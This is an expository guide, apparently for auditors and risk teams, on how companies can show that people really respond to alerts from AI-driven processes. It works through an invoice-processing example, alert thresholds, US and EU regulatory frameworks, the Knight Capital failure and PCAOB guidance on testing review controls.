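Time to detect runs from the first affected case until a person or monitoring system detects the fault. In the example it is 12 days. The measure is useful because harm accumulates during that time, but it depends on searching for earlier cases. A team that never does so can date the fault to the day of the alert and report a detection time of zero. The company should therefore leave the time blank for any alert where the fault's start date is not documented.

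Time to first action, here 30 minutes, shows whether alerts reach someone who can act. The measurement should end at the first containment step or documented check, because people can easily acknowledge an alert without acting on it. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, notes that if a company sets targets for acknowledging alerts, people will acknowledge them quickly without necessarily resolving them.

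Time to close, two weeks in the example, can reveal stalled investigations, but people can shorten it by closing alerts before they have tested the repair or finished the look-back. The average is also misleading when there are few alerts. If nine alerts take one day each and a tenth takes 30, the average is 3.9 days. If the next quarter has no difficult case, the average falls to one day, although nobody works faster. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on software failures by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that average recovery times are poorly suited to decisions and trend analysis. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warn that such averages and raw incident counts also create perverse incentives. A list of open alerts with their ages is more informative than an average.

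The number of reopened cases helps show whether staff are closing alerts too early. Staff can keep it low by opening a new alert each time the fault returns, so the company should link alerts by cause and count repeated causes as well. The number can also be low because nobody rechecks closed alerts. Emett and colleagues recommend reviewing the quality of closed cases. Each quarter, someone from the risk function could try to reach the owner's conclusion on a few closed alerts using only the record and the stored documents. If they can't, the owner should reopen the alert.

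## What laws, supervisors and control frameworks ask for

The quarterly re-check of closed alerts compares the company's records with its own procedure. An outside auditor, bank examiner or regulator will compare those records with a law, supervisory guidance or a control framework, and what they can demand depends on which one they are applying. Most documents that deal with AI monitoring are voluntary.

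### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO published Emett and colleagues' guidance in February 2026 for organizations of any kind. It is voluntary, and a disclaimer describes it as general information rather than professional advice. Auditors are still likely to take it seriously, because it applies COSO's 2013 internal control framework, which most US-listed companies use to assess their controls over financial reporting.

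The guidance treats AI outputs as claims, so it lists five ways to support them and calls for more support for riskier uses. Staff can redo the work or check a sample, run test cases with known answers, compare the output with that of another model or a fixed algorithm, or monitor outputs for anomalies using thresholds that reflect the risk. An independent third party can also validate the system. The invoice company already uses some version of the first four.

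The definition of reliance is the most important part for an audit. Management relies on AI when it depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. For example, management is relying on AI if a system matches journal entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the postings after looking only at the system's output. If the control owner redoes the matching for all or some of the entries and records the review, this is no longer reliance, even though the AI system did the same work.

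Emett and colleagues want the same standard of evidence when management relies on AI as for any other control over financial reporting. The company needs the prompt, configuration and model version, a clear reason for how it chose its sample, a record of how it resolved exceptions, and enough stored evidence to support the control's design and operation. It may need less evidence if management does not rely on the AI. The record of resolved exceptions matters most for alerts because it can show that somebody dealt with them.

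At the invoice company, people re-check 400 invoices a week against the original documents, so this control does not rely on AI. If an AI grader took over the checking, management would be relying on the grader and would have to document its prompt and version and show what staff did about the invoices it rejected.

The definition has a weakness, because redoing "a sample" is enough to count as not relying on AI, and the guidance gives no minimum sample size. A manager who redid five of 12,400 matches could claim not to rely on AI. But finding no errors in five matches is compatible with an error rate of up to about 45%, so the approval would still depend on the AI output. An auditor should therefore ask how high an error rate the sample could have missed before accepting the lower standard of evidence.

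The guidance also recommends that companies regularly look for anomalies that nobody investigated in time. The suggested metrics include the age of open exceptions and the time taken to close a case, but none comes with a target value. Documentation, whose goal Emett and colleagues describe as "traceability, not paperwork", should show what someone evaluated, who approved it and when it changed.

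### US guidance on bank models

SR 26-2 is the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On April 17, 2026, it replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk results in violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

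Under SR 26-2, each bank sets its own performance thresholds and compares its models' outputs with real outcomes. An effective monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems, and documentation can help a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". Evidence of a human response is therefore good practice under the guidance, but not a requirement. SR 11-7 was firmer on at least one point, since it called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing can depend on the model, and for an immaterial model it may be enough to keep a record of it and watch whether it becomes more important.

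SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple calculations and software that follows fixed rules. If a bank ran the invoice process, SR 26-2 would cover a statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not the arithmetic checks or the language model that reads the invoices. The agencies still expect the bank's general risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded tools. Oddly, the bank would have less specific guidance for the language model, the least predictable part of the process, than for the fraud model.

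The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying SR 26-2, announced that the agencies would soon request public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this request as a plan. A November summary of the regulatory background by the law firm Steptoe does not mention the request, which suggests that the agencies had not issued it by then. The FDIC has issued its own request, but according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

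### What bank examiners may look for

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework that its examiners may use to evaluate generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI. The framework applies to the banks the OCC supervises but creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

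Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four risk tiers, based on factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how independently the system acts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

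According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a human reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop an action. The OCC warns that oversight may be ineffective if people approve large volumes or have too little time to intervene. A reviewer who approves 500 items in a seven-hour day has about 50 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare an invoice amount with a scan but is hardly enough to assess a loan application.

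The OCC also suggests that banks describe an AI system's limits in terms they can test. For example, a bank could write "the system posts invoices of up to $10,000 from approved suppliers" rather than "the system handles routine invoices". Mayer Brown explains that examiners may treat an action outside those limits as a control failure even if its result looks reasonable. If the invoice system changed a supplier's bank details without permission, the control would have failed even if the new details were correct.

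The framework suggests that after a harmful AI error, a bank identify all affected customers, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the corrections are complete. The look-back in the invoice example covered the first step and part of the second, but nobody independent verified the 171 corrections.

Banks should also be able to show what their AI systems did and how staff responded. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework's considerations include records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists materials that may be relevant in an examination, including escalation and override procedures and records of incidents and their remediation. This list is the law firm's advice, not an OCC requirement, but a bank without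 such records would struggle to show that its reviewers had ever intervened.

State supervisors have taken a similar approach. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many banks that the OCC does not supervise may face comparable questions.

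Examiners had started asking about AI before either framework existed. One of the unnamed sources in the CNA report said in June that AI came up in every bank examination. In October, Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cited two people as saying that federal regulators wanted to know how banks monitor and approve AI agents' actions and whether they can audit the agents' decisions. The regulators declined to comment. If the accounts are right, a bank may have to explain its monitoring to an examiner even though no AI-specific rule requires it.

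### Binding law in the European Union

The EU AI Act binds companies, but its main monitoring duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not systems that read supplier invoices.

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

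Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an alert or other information gives the deployer reason to believe that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

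The Act sets no general limit on errors. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and deployers can compare that figure with their own results. But as the hospital systems showed, accuracy in use can differ from accuracy in validation, so deployers still need a baseline.

The Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI until December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

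Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Having an employee click "approve" does not lift the restriction. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities explain that human oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They also expect companies to record the degree of human involvement when assessing the risks of the processing. An insurer whose reviewers accepted every one of 5,000 automated rejections would struggle to prove that the reviewers had any influence.

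### Insurers and voluntary standards

In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can issue. It sets out how regulators expect insurers to comply with existing state insurance laws when they use AI. Regulators expect insurers to have a written program for their use of AI, with testing that covers model drift, and may request the documentation during an investigation or examination. The bulletin lets each insurer decide how much drift is acceptable.

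The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and can be used by any organization. It calls for a plan for monitoring AI systems after deployment, including ways to appeal or override decisions and respond to incidents. NIST's accompanying Playbook suggests actions for applying the framework but is not a checklist. To follow the framework's guidance on monitoring, the invoice company would need to record overrides and escalations as well as errors.

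ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary unless a contract requires it, but a company that wants certification must meet its requirements. The company decides what to monitor, how and when, and keeps evidence of the results. When it fails to meet a requirement, it must document the failure, its response and the results of any corrective action. An unreviewed alert would normally be such a failure, because the company's own procedure requires a review. The standard is more explicit on this point than SR 26-2 or the NIST framework.

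### How long to keep the logs

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Emett and colleagues specify no retention period and ask only for sufficient evidence. Other laws can set much longer periods for particular records. US banks, for example, must keep suspicious activity reports and the supporting documents for five years.

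Six months would be too short for the invoice company, although the Act's minimum does not apply to it. If the company deleted its logs after six months, those for the March 9 alert would be gone by mid-September. An auditor testing the whole year the following January could read what the head of accounts payable wrote about her response, but could not check it against the system's log. The company should keep the logs at least until that year's audit is complete, and check that its vendor does the same. It also needs an end date, because logs that contain personal data may have to be deleted at some point.

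### Who sets the threshold

The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Whom it covers | Does it bind? | Who sets the alert threshold | Evidence that people responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSO guidance (Emett and colleagues) | Any organization | No | The organization, according to risk | Resolved exceptions, remediation log, sign-offs |
| SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | Mainly banks above $30 billion; no generative or agentic AI | No | The bank | Tracking of responses, as good practice |
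| OCC examiner framework | Banks the OCC supervises | No | The bank | Records that allow it to reconstruct significant actions |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider and deployer | Logs; notification and suspension when there is a risk |
| EU data-protection law | Organizations that make significant automated decisions about individuals | Yes | Not addressed | Proof of meaningful human involvement |
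| NAIC bulletin | Insurers in states that issue it | Through existing insurance law | The insurer | Documentation on request |
| NIST framework | Any organization | No | The organization | Ways to override decisions and respond to incidents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations that adopt it | Only for certification or by contract | The organization | Record of each failure, the response and its result |

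The few numbers in these documents are about the size of a bank or how long logs must be kept. None of the documents sets an acceptable error rate for a process like the invoice example. It is hard to see how one could, since a wrong invoice for $50 does much less harm than a wrongly refused loan.

Because the company is free to choose its warning level, it has to be able to defend its choice. An examiner could reasonably ask why the invoice company's warning level is 17 errors instead of 14, which would detect a rise sooner. A good answer would give the baseline, the expected number of false alarms at each level, the consequences of slower detection, and the name of the person who decided that fewer false alarms justified the delay. Saying that the software came with that setting would be a poor answer.

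## Why automated alerts alone do not show that oversight works

A company that can justify its alert threshold of 17 errors still has to show that someone responds when a sample contains that many. The monitoring software's log of alerts is good evidence of what the software did, but it contains little about what people did next, so it is not enough to prove oversight to an auditor.

### From the alert to the response

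On March 9, the head of accounts payable received an alert about 19 wrong invoices in the weekly sample. If the company had kept only the software's log, the entry might read "19 errors, threshold 17, e-mail sent 9:10". The entry would look the same if she had been on vacation, mistaken the e-mail for a duplicate, or decided to deal with it after month-end. The overpayments stopped because she read the message, understood that 19 errors were unlikely to be chance, and had the authority to hold the right supplier's payments, and because the extraction rule that IT added later worked.

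An alert prevents harm only if every step from delivery to repair succeeds. Suppose there are five steps (delivery, reading, understanding, action and a lasting repair), and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five then succeed for only 77% of alerts. The company could have a complete log of sent alerts despite these failures, or even if nobody had responded to any alert.

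The full record of the March alert is much stronger evidence. It links the 19 errors to a payment hold 30 minutes later, 212 corrected invoices, and a follow-up sample with no errors from that supplier. The company could hardly have achieved this if any of the five steps had failed. An auditor can therefore learn more from one outlier that staff followed to resolution than from a log of a hundred messages.

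One such case shows only that the whole chain worked once. A company that chooses its own example will choose a good one, so the auditor should select cases from a complete list.

### What a quiet log can mean

A log with no alerts for a whole year could be good news, but several kinds of failure would produce the same log. The table gives the chance that weekly samples of 400 invoices trigger no alert for a year.

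| Situation | Chance of no alert in 52 weeks |
|---|---|
| True error rate 2%, threshold 17 | 84% |
| True error rate 4%, threshold 17, but checkers miss half of the errors | 84% |
| True error rate 4%, threshold 30 | 96% |
| Alert software disconnected from the sample results | 100% |

A healthy process is no more likely to produce a year without alerts than failures such as a disconnected monitor are. If an auditor starts out 90% sure that the process is healthy and gives a 10% chance that the monitor is disconnected, a year without alerts should raise that 10% to almost 12%. An auditor cannot infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors, and the same rule applies to the absence of alerts.

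A log without alerts becomes useful once other evidence shows that the monitor works. With careful checkers and a threshold of 17, a true error rate of 4% would produce ten weeks in a row without an alert only about 0.3% of the time. To help show that the monitor works, the company should keep every weekly count, including those below the threshold. A series such as 7, 10, 5, 9 and 12 shows that someone drew the samples and that the counts vary about as much as they did in the baseline. Missing weeks, or the same count every week, would suggest a problem with the measurement.

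The company can also test the alert. Once a quarter, someone from the risk function could enter a fictitious result of 20 errors without telling the control owner, and record when she opens the sample to investigate. This tests whether the alert is delivered and read and whether she starts to investigate, but not whether she would find the cause of a real fault.

### Knight Capital's 97 e-mails

In 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its staff failed to act on automated messages about a software error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

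Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A new type of order activated it. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, the function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges.

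From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. Over the next 45 minutes or so, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

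Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them, so the case is weaker evidence about people who ignore alarms than it may first appear. It does show that sending a message is not evidence that anyone will act on it. Knight's records contained 97 accurate reports of the fault, the first sent almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and none reduced the loss. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events.

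Once trading began, senior staff at Knight saw positions building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limits, so viewers had to know them, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such incidents and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In doing so, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

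That response made things worse, but an auditor who measured only the time to first action would have rated it well because it was quick. Knight had assessed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which Knight agreed to pay without admitting or denying the findings.

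### What a signature proves

Auditors have often accepted weak evidence of a human response. In its 2010 inspections, the PCAOB found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%), the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal control. In that and later years, inspectors often found that auditors had poorly tested management review controls, in which a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates significant differences. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains how auditors should test such controls.

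Monitoring an AI-driven process has the same structure. The baseline provides the expected figure, the threshold determines which differences are significant, and the control owner investigates them. The staff guidance is therefore relevant to AI monitoring, although it was written for budgets and balance sheets.

According to the guidance, a sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. For selected reviews, the auditor should obtain evidence of the steps the reviewer took to identify and investigate significant differences. The auditor should also evaluate the reviewer's conclusions, including whether the reviewer properly investigated possible misstatements and whether the company made any necessary corrections.

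The guidance gives the example of a company with four branches. Every month, each branch's controller compares its expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. For selected months, the auditor repeats the comparison using the controller's information and checks whether it produces the same differences. She also attends some of the discussions or reads summaries of them, and checks the conclusions and any corrections. A signature beside "reviewed, OK" for the March alert would not show which differences the reviewer found, what was discussed, or what was concluded or corrected.

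### Precision and the criteria for investigation

Responding thoroughly to alerts is of limited use if they are too rare or too crude to reveal important errors. In the PCAOB guidance, a control's precision is its ability to catch such errors. The main test is whether the control would prevent or detect, in time, errors that could make the financial statements materially wrong. The table applies the guidance's six precision factors to the invoice company.

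| Factor | More precise | Less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of the review | Find and correct wrong invoices | Explain why this month's total differs from last month's |
| Level of aggregation | Missing fields for each supplier | Missing fields for the whole company |
| Consistency | A sample every week | A sample when staff have time |
| Connection to the risk | Compare amounts with the original documents | Watch the average confidence score |
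| Predictability of expectations | A stable baseline of about eight errors | A newly acquired business with no history |
| Criteria for investigation | An alert at 17 errors | An alert at 30 errors |

Breaking a sampled measure into segments does not always help, because error rates for small segments are very uncertain. An auditor who asks for more detail should first find out how many cases each figure would be based on.

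The criteria for investigation are the alert thresholds. Suppose an error of $1 million would be material for the company with four branches, and controllers investigate only differences above $900,000. Two branches could each overstate expenses by $600,000 and nobody would investigate, although the combined error of $1.2 million would be material. With a threshold of $100,000, controllers would have to investigate both. This is why the guidance considers a control less precise if its threshold is close to the amount that would be material.

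This factor also shows a limitation of the invoice company's warning level, which counts errors regardless of their size. A week with only three wrong invoices produces no alert, even if one of them is wrong by $500,000, and lowering the threshold from 17 to 14 would not change that. An external auditor would consider the weekly sample precise only in combination with another control, such as mandatory review of large invoices.

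### The guidance today

In December 2025, the PCAOB still included the 2013 guidance in *Staff Guidance*, its list of current guidance. The 2013 guidance presents the staff's views and does not set rules. It cites Auditing Standard No. 5, which the PCAOB has since archived, but AS 2201 still requires auditors to test controls directly.

The PCAOB has discussed AI more often in the past two years, mostly focusing on what it still needs to do. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the board had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance on using AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In 2026, the PCAOB asked for public comments on its priorities through 2030. Board member George Botic specifically invited views on updating audit standards as companies and auditors use more AI,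 according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities*.

In April 2026, PCAOB staff published a report on their conversations with more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's audit. The conversations covered technology risks, as King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* notes. According to Accounting Today, the PCAOB found that chairs increasingly turn to their auditors to understand the effects of AI.

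*What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB announced five specialized enforcement units on November 10, 2026, including a Super Intelligence Unit. The new unit does not change what counts as evidence. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, writes that existing standards still largely govern the AI tools auditors themselves use. Auditors also have to apply general principles, such as those in the 2013 guidance, to the monitoring of a client's AI. These principles carry over fairly well because a signature is equally uninformative whether a person or a model produced the figures.

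### Automated controls that auditors test once

Auditors accept some automated controls after a single test, as with benchmarking, if the IT controls around them hold, so evidence of individual responses might seem unnecessary.

The alert rule is such a control because the software applies it the same way every time. The auditor could enter one sample result with 16 errors and another with 17, and check that only the second triggers an e-mail to the head of accounts payable. If she also confirms that nobody changed the rule or the recipient during the year, she has good evidence that every recorded count of 17 or more produced a message.

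The strength of this evidence depends on the surrounding controls. If several people could change the threshold without leaving a trace, a successful test in June would be weak evidence that the alert still worked in November. The PCAOB guidance notes that a single weak IT control can impair several others. It also criticizes audit firms that relied on system-generated reports without testing the logic of the queries behind them. If a query left out one of the company's offices, the list of alerts could look orderly but omit that office's alerts.

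Unlike the alert rule, people do not behave the same way every time. The head of accounts payable may be thorough in March and overwhelmed in December. If she neglected one alert in five, an auditor who examined a single alert at random would still have an 80% chance of finding a proper response. Testing the alert rule also does not cover the error count, which comes from people who re-check invoices. The auditor can do less work on the software, but needs evidence from several occasions of how people re-checked invoices and responded to alerts.

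### When human review is a formality

Evidence that a person responded may also give a bad system more credibility than it deserves. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms without fixing them. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm because a person was officially in charge.

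The experiments on automation bias support the first point, and workload makes the problem worse. Green noted that people who oversee automated decisions, such as bans on Gmail accounts, are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Human oversight can work in some settings. Green acknowledges a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The practical question for a company is whether its own oversight works. Invoice reviewers have an advantage over many officials because they can compare the output with a document, while an official predicting whether someone will commit a crime has nothing comparable to check.

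Green's criticism is strongest against policies that require only a person's presence. A company can find out whether its review is a formality by planting errors, measuring how many its reviewers catch, and tracking alerts until they are resolved. If reviewers accept 98 of 100 planted errors, the company has evidence that the review isn't working and should stop citing it as a safeguard.

Even good records of how staff respond to alerts cannot show that a company should be using the system at all. Suppose an insurer's model unfairly rejects claims from one region, and already did so when the insurer set its baseline. The rejection rate stays normal, and the unfair rejections continue even if staff handle every alert properly. Green's proposal addresses this problem before deployment by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm and to support its plan for human oversight with empirical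 evidence. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

A private company has no equivalent of that democratic approval, but its risk team can require the same evidence before an AI system goes live. The invoice company, for example, could run a trial in which reviewers process a month's queue with planted errors. If they caught 30% of the errors instead of the expected 70%, management would know before launch that it could not rely on them to catch the model's mistakes.

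### What documentation costs

Evidence of a response takes time to produce. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, studied how companies and auditors deal with reviews that require a lot of judgment. They conducted 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with those companies' audit teams.

The accounting staff consistently complained that auditors expected ever more documentation with little added benefit. Some believed they had to record every detail of the data, their reasoning and their discussions. The extra detail then led to more questions, which required more documentation. Many blamed PCAOB inspections for making auditors too cautious. Smaller companies tended to be more frustrated, since even a few more employees can be a significant expense for them.

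The same people reported benefits, such as clearer responsibilities and a better understanding of the financial figures. Most believed that the US law requiring these assessments, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, had improved financial reporting. The study did not measure costs or the effect of documentation on errors, and it included no regulators or inspectors. The Center for Audit Quality, which promotes policies on behalf of public company auditors, and the research affiliate of an association of financial executives supported the study. Fogarty and colleagues state that the views are their own and advise readers to interpret the results within the limits of the data.

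The complaints are a good reason to match the amount of documentation to the risk. Suppose the invoice company has 20 alerts a year about the whole process and spends 45 minutes documenting each. That adds up to 15 hours a year, a small burden compared with the harm from a fault that nobody fixes. If reviewers also spent ten minutes writing an explanation for each of the 1,340 invoices flagged every month, they would need 223 hours a month, far more than the 134 hours they spend on the reviews. For single invoices, the software can save the reviewer's name, the time, the original value and any correction, so reviewers need to write an explanation only for unusual cases.

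Companies can also produce evidence as they work. Some companies in the study set fixed dates for each step of a review, which created a record of when it took place. Others invited auditors to the meetings where managers discussed their assumptions and made decisions. An auditor who attends the monthly review of open alerts can see whether people question the figures, and staff have less to write down. Fogarty and colleagues also recommend agreeing at the start of the year on what to document, so that staff do not have to reconstruct the records months later.

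### Responses with no person in them

Some responses have to be automatic because people are too slow. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so even a perfect human response after five minutes would have come after about $50 million in losses. The SEC criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no automatic block on orders once the firm exceeded its financial limits. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

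For such a control, the company needs to prove that the software acted when it should have and that the action had the intended effect, not that someone read an alert. Suppose the invoice company's software stops automatic posting whenever more than 20% of the invoices in an hour lack an order number. One night, a data feed fails and triggers the rule at 2:14 a.m.

The monitoring log should contain the reading, the time and the stop command. The accounting system should separately show that automatic postings ended at 2:14 and did not resume until someone restarted them. Both records are needed because a stop command can fail, just as an e-mail can go unread. The company should also use the stored invoices to recalculate the hourly figures for a longer period and check that every hour above 20% led to a stop. Otherwise, it would have evidence only of the times the rule worked.

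If the rule has never taken effect, the company can trigger it with test invoices that cannot reach a supplier. As with the alert rule, a single test can be enough to rely on the rule for as long as the IT controls around it remain effective. The company should repeat the test after a change to the software. Knight changed the old function in its router in 2005 without retesting it, and the resulting fault stayed hidden for seven years.

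Even when the software stops posting automatically, whoever chose the 20% limit should be able to justify it, and someone has to decide when posting can safely resume. If the software restarts posting by itself, a named person should review the list of stops every month. Otherwise, a feed that fails at 2 a.m. and recovers by 3 a.m. could trigger the rule every night for a year without anyone looking for the cause.

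## How an auditor tests the monitoring

An auditor who examines the invoice company in January has a year of weekly samples, alerts and responses to review. The order of her tests matters. For example, if she picked alerts to examine before checking that the list was complete, she might miss those that staff had ignored.

| Test | Purpose | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Walk one case through the process | Learn where errors can enter and what should catch them | Staff work differently from the written procedure |
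| Recompute a threshold | Check that the limit follows from the baseline | Nobody can explain the number |
| Rebuild the list of alerts from raw data | Check that the list is complete | A reading crossed the threshold, but the list has no alert |
| Trace outliers forward | Check that people investigated and corrected them | Other systems have no trace of the recorded action |
| Trace known errors backward | Find problems that the monitoring misses | Several similar errors and no alert |
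| Trigger a test alert | Check that alerts reach someone who acts | The message goes to a former employee |
| Compare threshold changes with approvals and alert volumes | Find changes that silenced alerts | Alerts fall after an unapproved change, but errors do not |

### Walking one invoice through

KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company management, describes the walkthrough as generally the most comprehensive way to understand a process. The auditor will learn most from an invoice that the weekly sample found to be wrong, because its path includes the monitoring. She could choose one of the packaging supplier's March invoices and follow it from the scan through the extracted amount, the posting, the weekly re-check and the alert to the correction. At each step, she asks the person who does the work to show her how they do it.

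An auditor might find that the clerks who re-check invoices have never counted a wrong tax code as an error, although the written definition includes it. The weekly counts would then have been too low all year, and so would any baseline calculated from them.

PCAOB inspectors found that some audit firms only asked and observed whether the process had changed significantly during their walkthroughs, or relied on what they knew from earlier years. This is especially risky with a hosted AI model, because the vendor may have changed it without telling the company's staff.

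### Recomputing a threshold

The auditor asks the control owner which weeks the baseline covers, why the company left any out, and why the warning level is 17 errors instead of 14. She then recalculates the warning level. The ten baseline weeks contain 80 errors in 4,000 invoices, or 2%. The control-chart formula gives a limit of 16.4 errors in 400 invoices, so the alert should come at 17. She checks that the software uses that number.

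If the software's alert threshold was 21 errors, the auditor would try to find out where that number came from. Including the three bad weeks from the earlier example (18, 20 and 22 errors) in the baseline gives 140 errors in 5,200 invoices and a limit of about 20.5. If that was the source, the company would have calculated its threshold partly from weeks that should have triggered an alert. At a true error rate of 4%, a weekly sample reaches 17 errors about 43% of the time, but reaches 21 only about 13% of the time.

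### Rebuilding the list of alerts

The auditor next asks for a list of the year's alerts about the process as a whole, including those about missing fields and changed layouts. The company exports 37 alerts from the software where staff record their investigations.

To check this list, she takes the raw readings for every measure that has an alert, applies the threshold in force on each date, and notes every reading that crossed it. Her list has 40 alerts, three more than the company's 37. The three extra alerts are from August. The export includes only alerts that someone has opened, and nobody opened those three, so she would not have found them by examining every alert on the company's list.

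Looking for gaps in the alerts' serial numbers is a quicker check, but it reveals only alerts that someone removed after the software created them, not alerts that the software failed to create.

The readings may also be incomplete, so the auditor compares the number of invoices in the monitoring data with the number in the accounting system. If the accounting system has 20,000 invoices for May and the monitoring data has only 17,500, a data feed was probably missing, and the rebuilt list is unreliable for that month. She also re-checks some of the sampled invoices against the original documents, because a wrong error count would make both lists wrong in the same way.

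### Tracing forward from an outlier

The auditor compares the record of each alert she selects with evidence from systems that the control owner does not control. The record of the March 9 alert puts the first payment hold at 9:40, so the payment system should show a hold on that supplier then. The accounting system should contain 171 corrections, and the supplier's account should show a credit of $1,560 on March 18. She also runs her own search for invoices in the new layout to see whether she also finds 236.

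If the payment system shows that the hold began on March 12, the record is wrong about the most important step. The auditor would then look for payments to the supplier during those three days.

The auditor should also choose some outliers that did not trigger an alert, such as the highest weekly counts below 17 and unusual invoices that clerks reported. For example, nobody had to investigate the February sample with 13 errors at the time, but the March investigators should have gone back to it because five of those errors came from the packaging supplier.

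### Tracing backward from a known error

Forward tracing starts with something the monitoring recorded, so it cannot reveal errors it missed. The auditor therefore also needs errors discovered in other ways, such as through supplier complaints, reversed entries or returned payments. She checks whether each one should have triggered an alert and, if so, whether it did.

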